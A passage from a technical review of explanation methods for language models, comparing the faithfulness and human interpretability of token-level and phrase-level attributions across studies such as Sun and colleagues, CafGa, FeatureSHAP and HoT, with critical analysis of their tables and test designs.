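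An intervention can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, just as deletion can produce strange text. Birardi and Paulo amplified features 20-fold by default, and some outputs then began with meaningless tokens. Most successes in their search came at strengths of about 2.4 or 6.9. Setting a component to zero carries a similar risk, since later layers may rely on its average output. Wang froze heads at their averages for this reason, while Arora and colleagues set neurons to zero.

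### What the replacement model leaves out

A transcoder only approximates the layer it imitates, and a feature graph can record the difference between their outputs as an error but cannot show what it represents. In the Dallas graph, 53% of the influence from the input tokens to the output passed through Birardi and Paulo's supernodes, compared with 30% for the human grouping, which used 21 features. The other 47% bypassed their supernodes, and this figure alone does not show how much was due to the transcoder's errors and how much to features the method left ungrouped.

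ADAG avoids this error by using the model's own neurons. But its simplified gradients are exact only for the original activity, so they may not predict what happens when an analyst sets a whole cluster to zero. ADAG also omits the start-of-text marker from its input profiles, although it receives most of the attribution in later layers.

All three ways of building a feature graph treat the attention weights as fixed. The graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last word of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Birardi and Paulo suspect this explains some of their failed swaps, because attention was free to change during the interventions. If an output depends mainly on which earlier token the model attends to, the step that selects that token may not belong to any supernode.

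## Are phrase-level explanations more faithful than token-level ones?

The evidence does not show that phrase-level explanations are more faithful overall. In the most direct comparison, a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, single tokens did better when the test removed the explanation from the text, while span pairs did better when the test kept only the explanation. In a deletion test, the best set of phrases also logically cannot beat the best set of individual tokens if both contain the same number of tokens.

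### Twelve settings

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and BART-base on SNLI and FEVER, which gave four classifiers with test F1 scores between 84.9% and 89.5%. They explained each classifier with three base methods and compared tokens, token pairs and span pairs in the resulting 12 settings.

| Base method | Score of a single token | Score of a token pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Estimated from samples | Effect of each token when its partner is present, averaged |
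| Attention | Weight between the token and the first token of the input | Weights between the two tokens, averaged |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up along the path to the real embedding | A similar calculation for the attention links between the two tokens |

To form span pairs, they ran the Louvain algorithm on the token-pair scores.

When scores come from attention, the three forms of explanation differ in more than their units. On BERT, single-token scores use the attention links of the special first token, which affect the label. Pair scores use top-layer links between ordinary words, which have no effect on it. This may be why single-token explanations were most comprehensive when they used attention on BERT but Shapley values on BART, where classifiers normally use a token other than the first. The Shapley settings give a cleaner comparison of the three forms.

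Sun and colleagues describe the score for a pair of spans as the average of the token-pair scores inside it, but their printed formula divides the sum by the number of tokens instead of the number of token pairs. If every token pair scores 0.10, the formula gives 0.05 for two one-token spans and 0.15 for two three-token spans. If the software followed the formula, it favoured long spans.

### The budget rule

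The span pairs set the token budget for each input. If $T_{\text{span}}(x,k)$ is the set of distinct tokens in the top $k$ span pairs for input $x$, the budget is

$$\theta_{x,k} = |T_{\text{span}}(x,k)|.$$

The faithfulness tests used $k = 3$. For example, if the top three span pairs contain 12 distinct tokens, the other explanations may use their top 12 tokens, or as many top token pairs as it takes to reach 12 distinct tokens. The baselines are random tokens, token pairs and span pairs, matched to the average budget across the dataset.

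The tests replace tokens with the model's mask token. Comprehensiveness is the share of tests in which masking the explanation's tokens changes the predicted label. Sufficiency is the share in which masking all the other tokens leaves the label unchanged.

In each test, span pairs and individual tokens end with the same token budget, but their budgets may differ at earlier steps. The formulas can be read as matching the budget at every step, but the appendix describes adding one item at a time and averaging the results. If each of the three span pairs has four tokens, the span pairs use 4, 8 and then 12 tokens, an average of 8, while the individual tokens use 1 through 12, an average of 6.5. Span pairs would then have an advantage in both tests, because on average they would remove more text in one and keep more in the other.

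### The faithfulness results

The first two rows count the settings in which each form came first. Sun and colleagues do not give the count for token pairs on sufficiency, so the 2 is the total number of settings minus the other counts.

| | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most comprehensive | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Most sufficient | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Comprehensiveness compared with random | Always better | Mostly worse with integrated gradients | Always better |
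| Sufficiency compared with random | Always better | Little or no better on FEVER | Little or no better on FEVER |

Span pairs never came first on comprehensiveness in the 12 settings, and this is the clearest result. If the three forms were equally good and the settings independent, the chance of a given form winning none would be under 1%. Seven wins are weaker evidence, because under the same assumptions there is about a 20% chance that one of the three forms would win at least seven. The settings share models and data, so these figures overstate the certainty. Sun and colleagues published the scores as charts, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

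The possible advantage in budget could account for some of the span pairs' wins on sufficiency. They lost on comprehensiveness despite this possible advantage, which strengthens that result.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high sufficiency score is good. Higher scores are better under the definition in the main text, but lower scores are better according to the captions of the detailed charts. The appendix describes the score as an average of prediction changes, which would also make lower scores better. The conclusion about span pairs is correct only if the researchers' reading of the charts matches the score they calculated.

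### Why do the two measures disagree?

Sun and colleagues suggest that spans include tokens that contribute little to the prediction, which lowers comprehensiveness, but that their coherence provides more meaningful information when the model receives nothing else. The example of "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking" shows how this could happen with a budget of four tokens:

| Explanation | Left after removal | Left when only the explanation is kept |
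|---|---|---|
| "women", "running", "men", "walking" | "Two … are …" and "Two … are …" | "… women … running" and "… men … walking" |
| "Two women" + "Two men" | "… are running" and "… are walking" | "Two women …" and "Two men …" |

Deleting the four single tokens removes both contradictions. Deleting the phrases uses half of the budget on "Two" and leaves the contradiction between running and walking, so the label may not change. When only the explanation is kept, the phrase-level one leaves two intact noun phrases, while the token-level one leaves isolated words. A classifier fine-tuned on complete sentences may handle the noun phrases better, although they contain less evidence for the label.

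Fixing the length of an explanation can force a phrase to include irrelevant words. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) let the share of the text used as an explanation vary between inputs. On a dataset of medical texts, the average share fell from 10% to 7%. The shorter explanations were more comprehensive in most cases, and the improvement was larger for unbroken spans than for separate tokens.

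High sufficiency could mean that the model used the phrase as a unit, or only that the phrase left it with more readable text. The FEVER results point towards the second explanation, because random span pairs kept the label about as well as the extracted ones, so choosing spans by their attribution scores added little. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak FEVER results to the longer inputs, which may make the model harder to explain. A useful control would be to take the top-ranked tokens, add their immediate neighbours until the budget ran out, and check whether sufficiency rose to the level of the span pairs.

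They also argue that low comprehensiveness is not always a drawback, because people prefer simple explanations with few causes. This preference is a reason to value short explanations, but it does not make them more faithful.

### What equal budgets rule out

Suppose a test allows $B$ tokens. Let $\mathcal{T}_B$ be the collection of all sets of up to $B$ tokens, and let $\mathcal{P}_B$ contain only those sets that consist of whole phrases. Every set in $\mathcal{P}_B$ is also in $\mathcal{T}_B$, so

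$$\max_{R \in \mathcal{P}_B}\bigl[f(D)-f(D\setminus R)\bigr] \;\le\; \max_{R \in \mathcal{T}_B}\bigl[f(D)-f(D\setminus R)\bigr].$$

The best set of phrases therefore cannot be more comprehensive than the best set of tokens. The same reasoning applies to sufficiency and to any test that depends only on which tokens the explanation contains. There are 70 ways to choose four tokens from the two four-word sentences above, but only 25 of them form a single span pair, with one unbroken span in each sentence.

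*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) used the simplest form of both kinds of selection, taking either the $k$ tokens with the highest scores or the contiguous span of $k$ tokens with the highest total score. The span's total never exceeds that of the top $k$ tokens, but the span can still do better in a deletion test because the scores only estimate how much each token matters, and the effect of removing several tokens is not the sum of their separate effects.

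Consider an invented review, "A warm, charming film with good music", and a budget of two words. "Warm" and "charming" can substitute for each other, so removing either one has little effect:

| Words removed | Fall in the probability of a positive label |
|---|---|
| "warm" | 0.04 |
| "charming" | 0.04 |
| "good" | 0.10 |
| "music" | 0.06 |
| "good" and "music" (the two top tokens) | 0.15 |
| "warm" and "charming" (a phrase) | 0.50 |

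The phrase does much better than the token ranking, but no better than the best set of tokens, because that set is also "warm" and "charming". The ranking missed this set because it scored each word separately. Ju and colleagues' hierarchies also improved deletion results by finding groups of words that single-word scores had missed.

Phrases can also outperform individual tokens because they keep the text readable. If keeping "Two" next to "women" helps the model process the sentence, the best token set will include both words. A token ranking may leave out "Two" because it has little influence by itself.

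The limit also doesn't account for how hard it is to find the best set. A text of 60 tokens has about 75 billion sets of ten tokens. If the same text consists of 12 phrases of five tokens, it has only 66 pairs of phrases, and a researcher could test them all. Searching through phrases could therefore produce a more faithful explanation than an unreliable token ranking, even though a better set of tokens might exist. If a phrase-level explanation scores higher than a token-level one with the same number of tokens, the result is best seen as evidence that the token ranking was poor or that the test favoured readable text.

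### Can a second model predict the first?

Sun and colleagues also measured simulatability, here by training a second model to predict the first one's outputs. The second model had the same architecture and received the original text with the explanation marked in it. The score is its gain in F1 over another model that received no explanations:

$$\text{gain} = F1_{\text{with explanations}} - F1_{\text{without explanations}}.$$

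The explanation was either the highest-scoring span pair or the same number of tokens in one of the other forms. Symbols around the marked words showed their positions and ranks. The table gives the gains in F1 points.

| Model, dataset and base method | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI, Shapley | 2.7 | 1.9 | **3.2** |
| BERT, SNLI, attention | 1.0 | 0.6 | **2.0** |
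| BERT, SNLI, integrated gradients | 1.3 | 1.1 | **4.2** |
| BERT, FEVER, Shapley | **3.9** | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| BERT, FEVER, attention | 2.2 | 3.9 | **5.2** |
| BERT, FEVER, integrated gradients | 1.7 | 4.3 | **5.1** |
| BART, SNLI, Shapley | **8.3** | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| BART, SNLI, attention | 1.5 | 4.3 | **7.4** |
| BART, SNLI, integrated gradients | 5.9 | 4.7 | **6.6** |
| BART, FEVER, Shapley | 6.7 | 5.5 | **7.2** |
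| BART, FEVER, attention | 1.6 | 2.5 | **2.7** |
| BART, FEVER, integrated gradients | 0.7 | 1.3 | **1.8** |

According to the study's text, span pairs came first in 9 of the 12 settings, with gains of up to 7.9 points, but in the table they come first in 10. The original table highlights 6.7 rather than 7.2 as the best result for BART on FEVER with Shapley values, which may explain the difference. The largest gain, 8.3 points, came from single tokens.

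The result also depended on how the researchers presented the explanations. When they added the explanation to the end of the text instead of marking it in place, span pairs came first in eight settings, but in only two of the six with BERT. Span pairs led single tokens by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for marking in place. Span pairs therefore have a fairly consistent advantage in this test.

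This advantage is not direct evidence of faithfulness. The second model receives explanations at test time as well as during training, and each explanation depends on the output that the model has to predict. The choice of words in an explanation can therefore reveal the output, although Sun and colleagues consider the setup safe because the explanations contain only words from the input. For example, a method that marked the first words of the text for "entailment" and the last words for "contradiction" would make the output easy to predict without identifying anything the first model had used. The results also include no random explanations for comparison, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from the format.

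The second model also receives information about how the marked words are ranked and paired, so two explanations with the same words can have different scores. The equal-budget argument therefore does not apply here.

### Agreement with human annotations

The human annotations came mainly from SpanEx, the dataset of phrase pairs that people had marked. Sun and colleagues measured agreement by average precision. Going down an explanation's ranking, this measure records the share of chosen items that annotators had also marked (precision, $P_i$) and the share of marked items found so far (recall, $R_i$):

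$$AP = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i.$$

The next table compares individual words, after splitting up the span pairs. The ranges cover the three base methods, and the scores are percentages.

| Model and dataset | Single tokens | Random tokens | Span pairs | Random span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 70.7–77.6 | 76.3 | 75.6–78.3 | 77.0 |
| BERT, FEVER | 56.9–61.1 | 63.1 | 67.0–72.2 | 67.5 |
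| BART, SNLI | 65.7–73.7 | 73.3 | 76.3–82.8 | 70.0 |
| BART, FEVER | 52.2–59.4 | 60.9 | 65.3–70.2 | 69.5 |

Span pairs had the highest agreement in 8 of the 12 settings and token pairs in the other 4. Single tokens beat random tokens in only two settings. The random scores are high, probably because annotators had marked most of the words.

Much of the spans' advantage seems to come from their shape. On FEVER, random span pairs agreed with the annotations more closely than single tokens did under any base method. The extracted span pairs beat random ones in only 7 of the 12 settings.

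A stricter test is whether an explanation connects the same items as the annotators did. Span pairs beat token pairs in all 12 settings, but random span pairs also beat random token pairs every time. Finding the words that people consider important was easier than pairing them as people did. The highest agreement on pairs was 57.4%, for span pairs based on BERT's attention on SNLI, where agreement on individual words was 78.3%.

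Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with people. Earlier, *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that the passages people marked did not necessarily have high comprehensiveness or sufficiency. These passages scored better on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency in more accurate models.

### Does low entropy make an explanation simple?

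The fourth property, complexity, is how evenly an explanation spreads its scores. Sun and colleagues divide each absolute score by the total and calculate the entropy of these shares, as CLUE does with label probabilities. Four equal scores give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94. Lower entropy means a simpler explanation, on the assumption that people understand it more easily when a few items stand out.

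Span pairs had the lowest entropy in six of the twelve settings, single tokens in four and token pairs in one. Span pairs and single tokens tied for lowest in the other. The two largest gaps between span pairs and single tokens both favoured span pairs: 2.38 against 3.19 with integrated gradients for BART on FEVER, and 1.11 against 1.64 with attention for BERT on SNLI. The largest gap in favour of single tokens was 2.57 against 2.90, with integrated gradients for BERT on FEVER. Token pairs had higher entropy than random scores in eight settings.

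The poor result for token pairs may partly reflect how the test selects them. For each form of explanation, the entropy covers only as many items as the input has span pairs. SNLI inputs had about 14 span pairs, but a 14-token premise and an eight-token hypothesis have 112 token pairs. The 14 highest scores out of 112 are likely to be close together, which raises the entropy.

Entropy also ignores the length of each item. A pair of ten-word spans counts as one item, just as a single token does, so an explanation with low entropy can still be long.

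### Evidence from decoder-only models

Sun and colleagues left out large decoder-only models, the type behind most current chatbots, because they require so much computation. Sun's 2026 thesis reprints the comparison without changing its scientific content. It also discusses a related experiment that used each form of explanation to guide a model that wrote its reasons in sentences. Token pairs and span pairs improved the faithfulness of the written reasons more than single tokens did on a version of SNLI, but single tokens helped most on ComVE, where the model has to identify the more sensible of two statements. Sun suggests that relations between parts of the input matter less in that task. If so, the best form depends on the task, although the experiment measured the faithfulness of the written reasons, not of the tokens and spans.

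Most tests on decoder-only models do not isolate the effect of the unit of explanation, such as a token or phrase. MExGen differed from its main competitor in both algorithm and spans, Amara and colleagues compared content words with all tokens, and Walker and Ewetz tested only sentences.

*Tokengeist* comes closer, because it changes the unit while keeping the attribution method the same. Its experiment compared words with sentences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 122 targets from 20 conversations. The better unit depended on the attribution method. Sentences worked better with two attention-based methods. The suggested reason is that attention often concentrates on punctuation and special tokens, so a single function word can dominate a short unit. Averaging over a sentence reduces the effect of these peaks. Words worked better with a third method, AttnTrace, and on one dataset they raised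 the share of correct sources found by 28 percentage points. However, the experiment did not include phrases, and it measured whether each method found the right source, not whether removing that source changed the output.

Huang and Chan give an example of phrase-like evidence doing less well in a deletion test. In a negative film review, their token-level method Grad-ELLM highlighted "very little positive" instead of only "positive", which makes the explanation much easier to understand. Across their datasets, however, it came second in the deletion test with Llama and third with Mistral, and did slightly worse in a test that adds words back. They attribute this to the method giving many words similar scores, so that a little noise changes their order. Any phrase-level method that gives every word in a phrase the same score would also have this problem.

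One argument for grouping applies to all these models. *ICE* (2026) points out that some tokenizers split a meaningful unit into many tokens, which spreads its attribution score across them. Summing the tokens' scores could correct this. But tokenization did not predict faithfulness in the paper's tests. With GPT-2, explanations scored 66% on Hindi, where the tokenizer expanded the text 8.1-fold, and only 15.8% on French, where the expansion was 1.8-fold.

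The same experiments show that the outcome can depend heavily on how a test removes text. Replacing the Hindi words with retrieved text, instead of deleting them, raised the score to 68.8% for GPT-2 but lowered it to 35.1% for Llama 3.1, a score that *ICE* classes as "anti-faithful". Sun and colleagues used only mask tokens, so their ranking of tokens and span pairs might also change with a different replacement.

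## Do people understand phrases better than single tokens?

No published user study appears to compare phrase highlights with token highlights directly, so it is unknown whether people understand phrases better. Studies have found that neighbouring words affect how important a highlighted word seems, and that people like explanations with meaningful segments. But neither finding shows that people learn more about the model from phrases.

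### How neighbouring words change the reading of a score

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read a word's highlight as intended, as a measure of how much the word mattered to the model. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews, with the words coloured at random strengths, and asked how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7. Because the colours were random, any consistent difference in ratings between equally coloured words had to come from the readers. The crowdworkers rated short words lower, perhaps because they cover a smaller coloured area. Showing the scores as bar charts removed this effect.

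Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) then studied the effect of neighbouring words in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. Participants rated one random word in each of 150 Wikipedia sentences, believing that a model was deciding whether each sentence was a fact. In one experiment, 64 people saw random colours. In another, 36 saw colours representing SHAP values for a BART model. Word length again affected the ratings in both experiments.

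The researchers analysed the ratings with an ordinal generalized additive mixed model. It treats the seven ratings as ordered steps on a hidden continuous scale $z$, and explains $z$ as a sum of curves:

$$z = s(\text{colour}) + s(\text{length}) + \cdots + t(\text{colour}, \text{left difference}) + t(\text{colour}, \text{right difference}) + b_{\text{participant}}.$$

The differences are between the neighbour's colour strength and the rated word's, and $b$ accounts for people who generally give high or low ratings. The model fits separate $t$ curves for neighbours in the same phrase as the rated word. Two neighbouring words count as a phrase if they form a small constituent and a strong collocation (they occur together unusually often), as in "ice hockey".

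| Neighbour | Effect with random colours | Effect with SHAP colours |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Rating moves towards the neighbour's colour (p = 0.038) | Not significant |
| Right, same phrase | Not significant (p = 0.578) | Towards it for weakly coloured words, away from it for moderately coloured ones |
| Left, different phrase | Away from it (p = 0.002) | Not significant |
| Right, different phrase | Away from it (p = 0.049) | Not significant |

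With random colours, a moderately coloured "York" would seem more important than its colour indicated if "New" was dark, and less important if a neighbour outside the phrase was dark.

Collocations therefore mattered in both experiments, but the effects came from neighbours on different sides of the word and were not always in the same direction. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the SHAP results differ because neighbouring words' SHAP values depend on each other. The SHAP experiment also had fewer participants. The effects of neighbours seem small in both experiments. With random colours, the test statistic was 581 for a word's own colour and no more than 1.5 for any neighbour term.

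These results give a reason to display phrases. If readers partly merge "New" and "York", they can misread the difference between two separate scores, and a single score for "New York" removes that difference. However, no participant saw a phrase with a single score. Adjacent phrases might influence each other as adjacent words do, and the effect of word length suggests that readers could overrate long phrases because they cover more coloured area.

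### CafGa: letting users choose the segments

CafGa, which Boyle and three colleagues at ETH Zurich presented at EMNLP 2025, lets users decide where each segment begins and ends:

1. The user writes a prompt and a rule that turns the response into yes or no, such as whether it contains the word "no".
2. The user starts with words, sentences or paragraphs as segments, and can select any phrase to separate it from the rest.
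3. CafGa removes different combinations of segments and requests ten responses to each shortened prompt. It estimates a Shapley value for each segment from the share of responses that meet the rule.
4. It displays the scores as a heatmap, together with a deletion curve and an insertion curve.

Both curves plot how far the prediction is from the original. The deletion curve repeats the comprehensiveness test with increasing amounts of text removed, so a large area under it is good. The insertion curve starts with an empty input and adds the highest-scoring segments first, so a small area is good. CafGa measures the amount of text removed or added in words, not segments, so long segments gain no advantage.

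In one example, GPT-4o mini declines to recommend a restaurant to a customer who won't eat raw meat. With sentences as segments, the explanation had a fidelity score of 0.77. After the user separated phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", the score rose to 0.96.

In the first stage of the user study, six people with machine-learning experience and four novices made explanations for five kinds of task. On a 1-to-7 scale, the experienced group gave CafGa 5.0 for ease of use and 5.8 for helping them understand the language model. The novices gave it 3.0 and 6.3. The study did not test what either group had understood.

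In the second stage, four other people with machine-learning training chose the most helpful of three explanations: one from the first stage, one by MExGen and one by PartitionSHAP. The table shows the percentage of times they chose each.

| Task | User-made | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions | 63 | 38 | 0 |
| Yelp reviews | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Prompts with errors | 50 | 0 | 50 |
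| HotpotQA questions | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Long articles | 63 | 38 | 0 |
| Overall | 64 | 28 | 8 |

There were ten sets of explanations, so the whole table covers at most 40 choices by four people. Choosing at random would favour the user-made explanations 33% of the time, so these four people probably did prefer them. The rows for individual tasks contain too few choices to interpret. The study also compared different ways of forming segments rather than phrases with tokens.

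It is unclear whether the user-made segments were also more faithful, because Boyle does not compare their fidelity scores with those of MExGen or PartitionSHAP, although CafGa calculates such scores. The rise from 0.77 to 0.96 comes from a single example that compares phrases with whole sentences. An automatic method that split the same sentences into phrases might have gained as much. Users can also check the curves and adjust the segments until the score improves, so a fair comparison would have to give the automatic method a similar number of attempts.

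### FeatureSHAP: reported usefulness and measured accuracy

Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, tested larger units on code generation and code summarization. Their method, FeatureSHAP, splits a programming request into parts such as the task description and each requirement, or splits a program into blocks. It then calculates a Shapley value for each part.

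They surveyed 37 people, whom they call practitioners, although 26 were PhD or master's students and only seven worked in industry. Each person rated the faithfulness and usefulness of six explanations of GPT-4.1 nano's output, three for each task, from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 for both qualities on both tasks, though one code-generation example had a median of 3 for faithfulness.

As in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' survey, participants couldn't see what the model relied on. The "faithfulness" question was whether the most strongly highlighted parts mattered most to the output, so the answers measure plausibility. The usefulness ratings record whether people thought the highlights would help them accept, change or reject the output, not whether their decisions improved. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the others.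 The survey also didn't compare these explanations with token-level ones.

Vitale and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate experiment without human participants. They inserted irrelevant text into the input, kept only the cases where the output stayed identical, and measured the share of attribution that went to the inserted text. An accurate method should give the inserted text almost none. The table shows the average shares for GPT-4.1 nano. For TokenSHAP, they summed the scores of the inserted tokens. In two of the tests, they also asked GPT-5 mini to estimate how much each part mattered.

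| Task and inserted text | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | Random scores | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation, nonsense | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.180 | – |
| Summarization, nonsense | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.181 | – |
| Code generation, part of another input | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.163 | 0.014 |
| Summarization, part of another input | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.190 | 0.031 |

FeatureSHAP also beat TokenSHAP on the three other models tested. The test is better evidence for larger units than the survey is, but it favours them. The researchers kept only cases where the output was the same with and without the insertion, so removing the whole insertion from the full input was guaranteed to change nothing. FeatureSHAP includes this comparison in its average. TokenSHAP removes separate tokens, and the model may react to the fragments that remain.

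GPT-5 mini did about as well as FeatureSHAP without information about how GPT-4.1 nano responded to changes. A method can therefore pass this test by recognising text that looks out of place. The test also doesn't check whether FeatureSHAP ranks the relevant parts correctly, which matters more to a programmer who wants to know why a requirement is missing from the code.

### Preference, speed, reading and prediction

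User studies of highlights measure at least four things: which explanations people choose or rate highly, how quickly they finish a task with them, whether they read them correctly (taking each part to be as important as the explanation indicates), and whether they can predict the model's output for a given input. Someone can read an unfaithful explanation correctly and still make wrong predictions because of it.

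An experiment in *HoT* (2025) shows that speed and accuracy can diverge. HoT prompts a model to mark the key facts in a question and in its own answer, so the highlights are spans the model chose, not attributions. Sixty-three students each judged whether ten answers were correct. Some saw the highlights, and others saw the same kind of answers with the highlights removed.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
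|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The students were faster with highlights but accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without them. On these figures, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The true threshold may be higher, because the improvement on correct answers is less than one standard error, while the decline on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors. These estimates assume that the two groups were equal in size and that the published standard deviations describe differences between students.

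Ratings can also diverge from prediction accuracy. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. Either a peak or a valley determined each curve's class, and a highlight showed where to look. The researchers shifted the highlight to cover the right region fully or only partly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

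| Overlap with the right region | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's ratings of the explanations correlated with how well those people predicted the AI only when the highlights were fully correct. If this also holds for text, high ratings are least informative when an explanation is unfaithful. The comparison between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive, so a small loss of faithfulness might not matter to readers. But Baer and colleagues chose curves because people have few intuitions about them, whereas readers of text usually have their own view of which words matter.

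*Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) and *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) measured prediction and ratings together for text as well. The first had ten participants read descriptions of word scores, and the second studied explanations based on concepts. The next table gives the main outcomes of the studies in this section.

| Study | What people saw | Preference or ratings | Speed | Correct reading | Correct prediction |
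|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuff and colleagues | Highlighted words | – | – | Yes | – |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Highlighted words | – | – | Yes | – |
| CafGa, Boyle | User-made and automatic segments | Yes | – | – | – |
| FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues | Parts of requests or programs | Yes | – | – | – |
| *HoT* | Spans marked by the model | – | Yes | – | – |
| Baer and colleagues | Highlighted parts of curves | Yes | – | – | Yes |
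| *Saliency Map Verbalization* | Descriptions of word scores | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations* | Concepts | Yes | – | – | Yes |

The two studies that measured whether people read explanations correctly used only single words, and the studies that measured prediction did not compare phrases with tokens. Sun and colleagues found that span pairs usually helped a second model predict the first, but the second model had learned from many explained examples and may not use explanations as a person would.

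### Can a fluent phrase mislead readers?

An unfaithful phrase could persuade readers because it resembles a reason a person might give. The HoT result makes this worry more credible, since highlighted spans led people to accept more wrong answers. However, the study did not test token highlights or vary the highlights' faithfulness, so highlighting in general could be the cause.

The meaning of a highlight also seems to matter. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance on the AI but made people reject correct answers more often. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants preferred a design that coloured every phrase by how factual it was. The researchers had written the scores by hand, so this preference does not show whether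 people can recognise accurate scores.

Detecting the effect requires an experiment that varies both the unit and the faithfulness of the explanation. It could use the classifier from the earlier example, which answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "men". Four groups of participants would see the classifier's answers to a series of sentence pairs, each with one kind of explanation:

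| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | "men" | "running" and "walking" |
| Phrases | "Two men" | "are running" and "are walking" |

Participants would rate how convincing the explanations were and then predict the classifier's answers to new pairs. These pairs would have no explanations, because an explanation could give away the answer. They should be pairs for which the classifier's rule and common sense give different answers. For example, if both sentences are "Two men are running", the classifier answers "contradiction", although a person would not. A fifth group without explanations would show how much people can learn from the classifier's answers alone.

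For each unit $u$, let $R$ be the average rating:

$$\Delta_u = R_{u,\,\text{faithful}} - R_{u,\,\text{unfaithful}}.$$

Suppose token explanations score 5.0 when faithful and 3.5 when unfaithful, while phrases score 5.5 and 5.3. Then $\Delta$ is 1.5 for tokens but only 0.2 for phrases, so phrases would make it harder to notice an unfaithful explanation. If people who saw unfaithful phrases also predicted worse than the group without explanations, the phrases would have misled them.

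A phrase covers more coloured area than a word, so the experiment should show scores as bars instead of colours. It would also need more participants than most of the studies above. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of about 9 percentage points in correct predictions. Testing whether such a difference is larger for phrases than for tokens would take about 100 people per group, or 400 across the four main groups.
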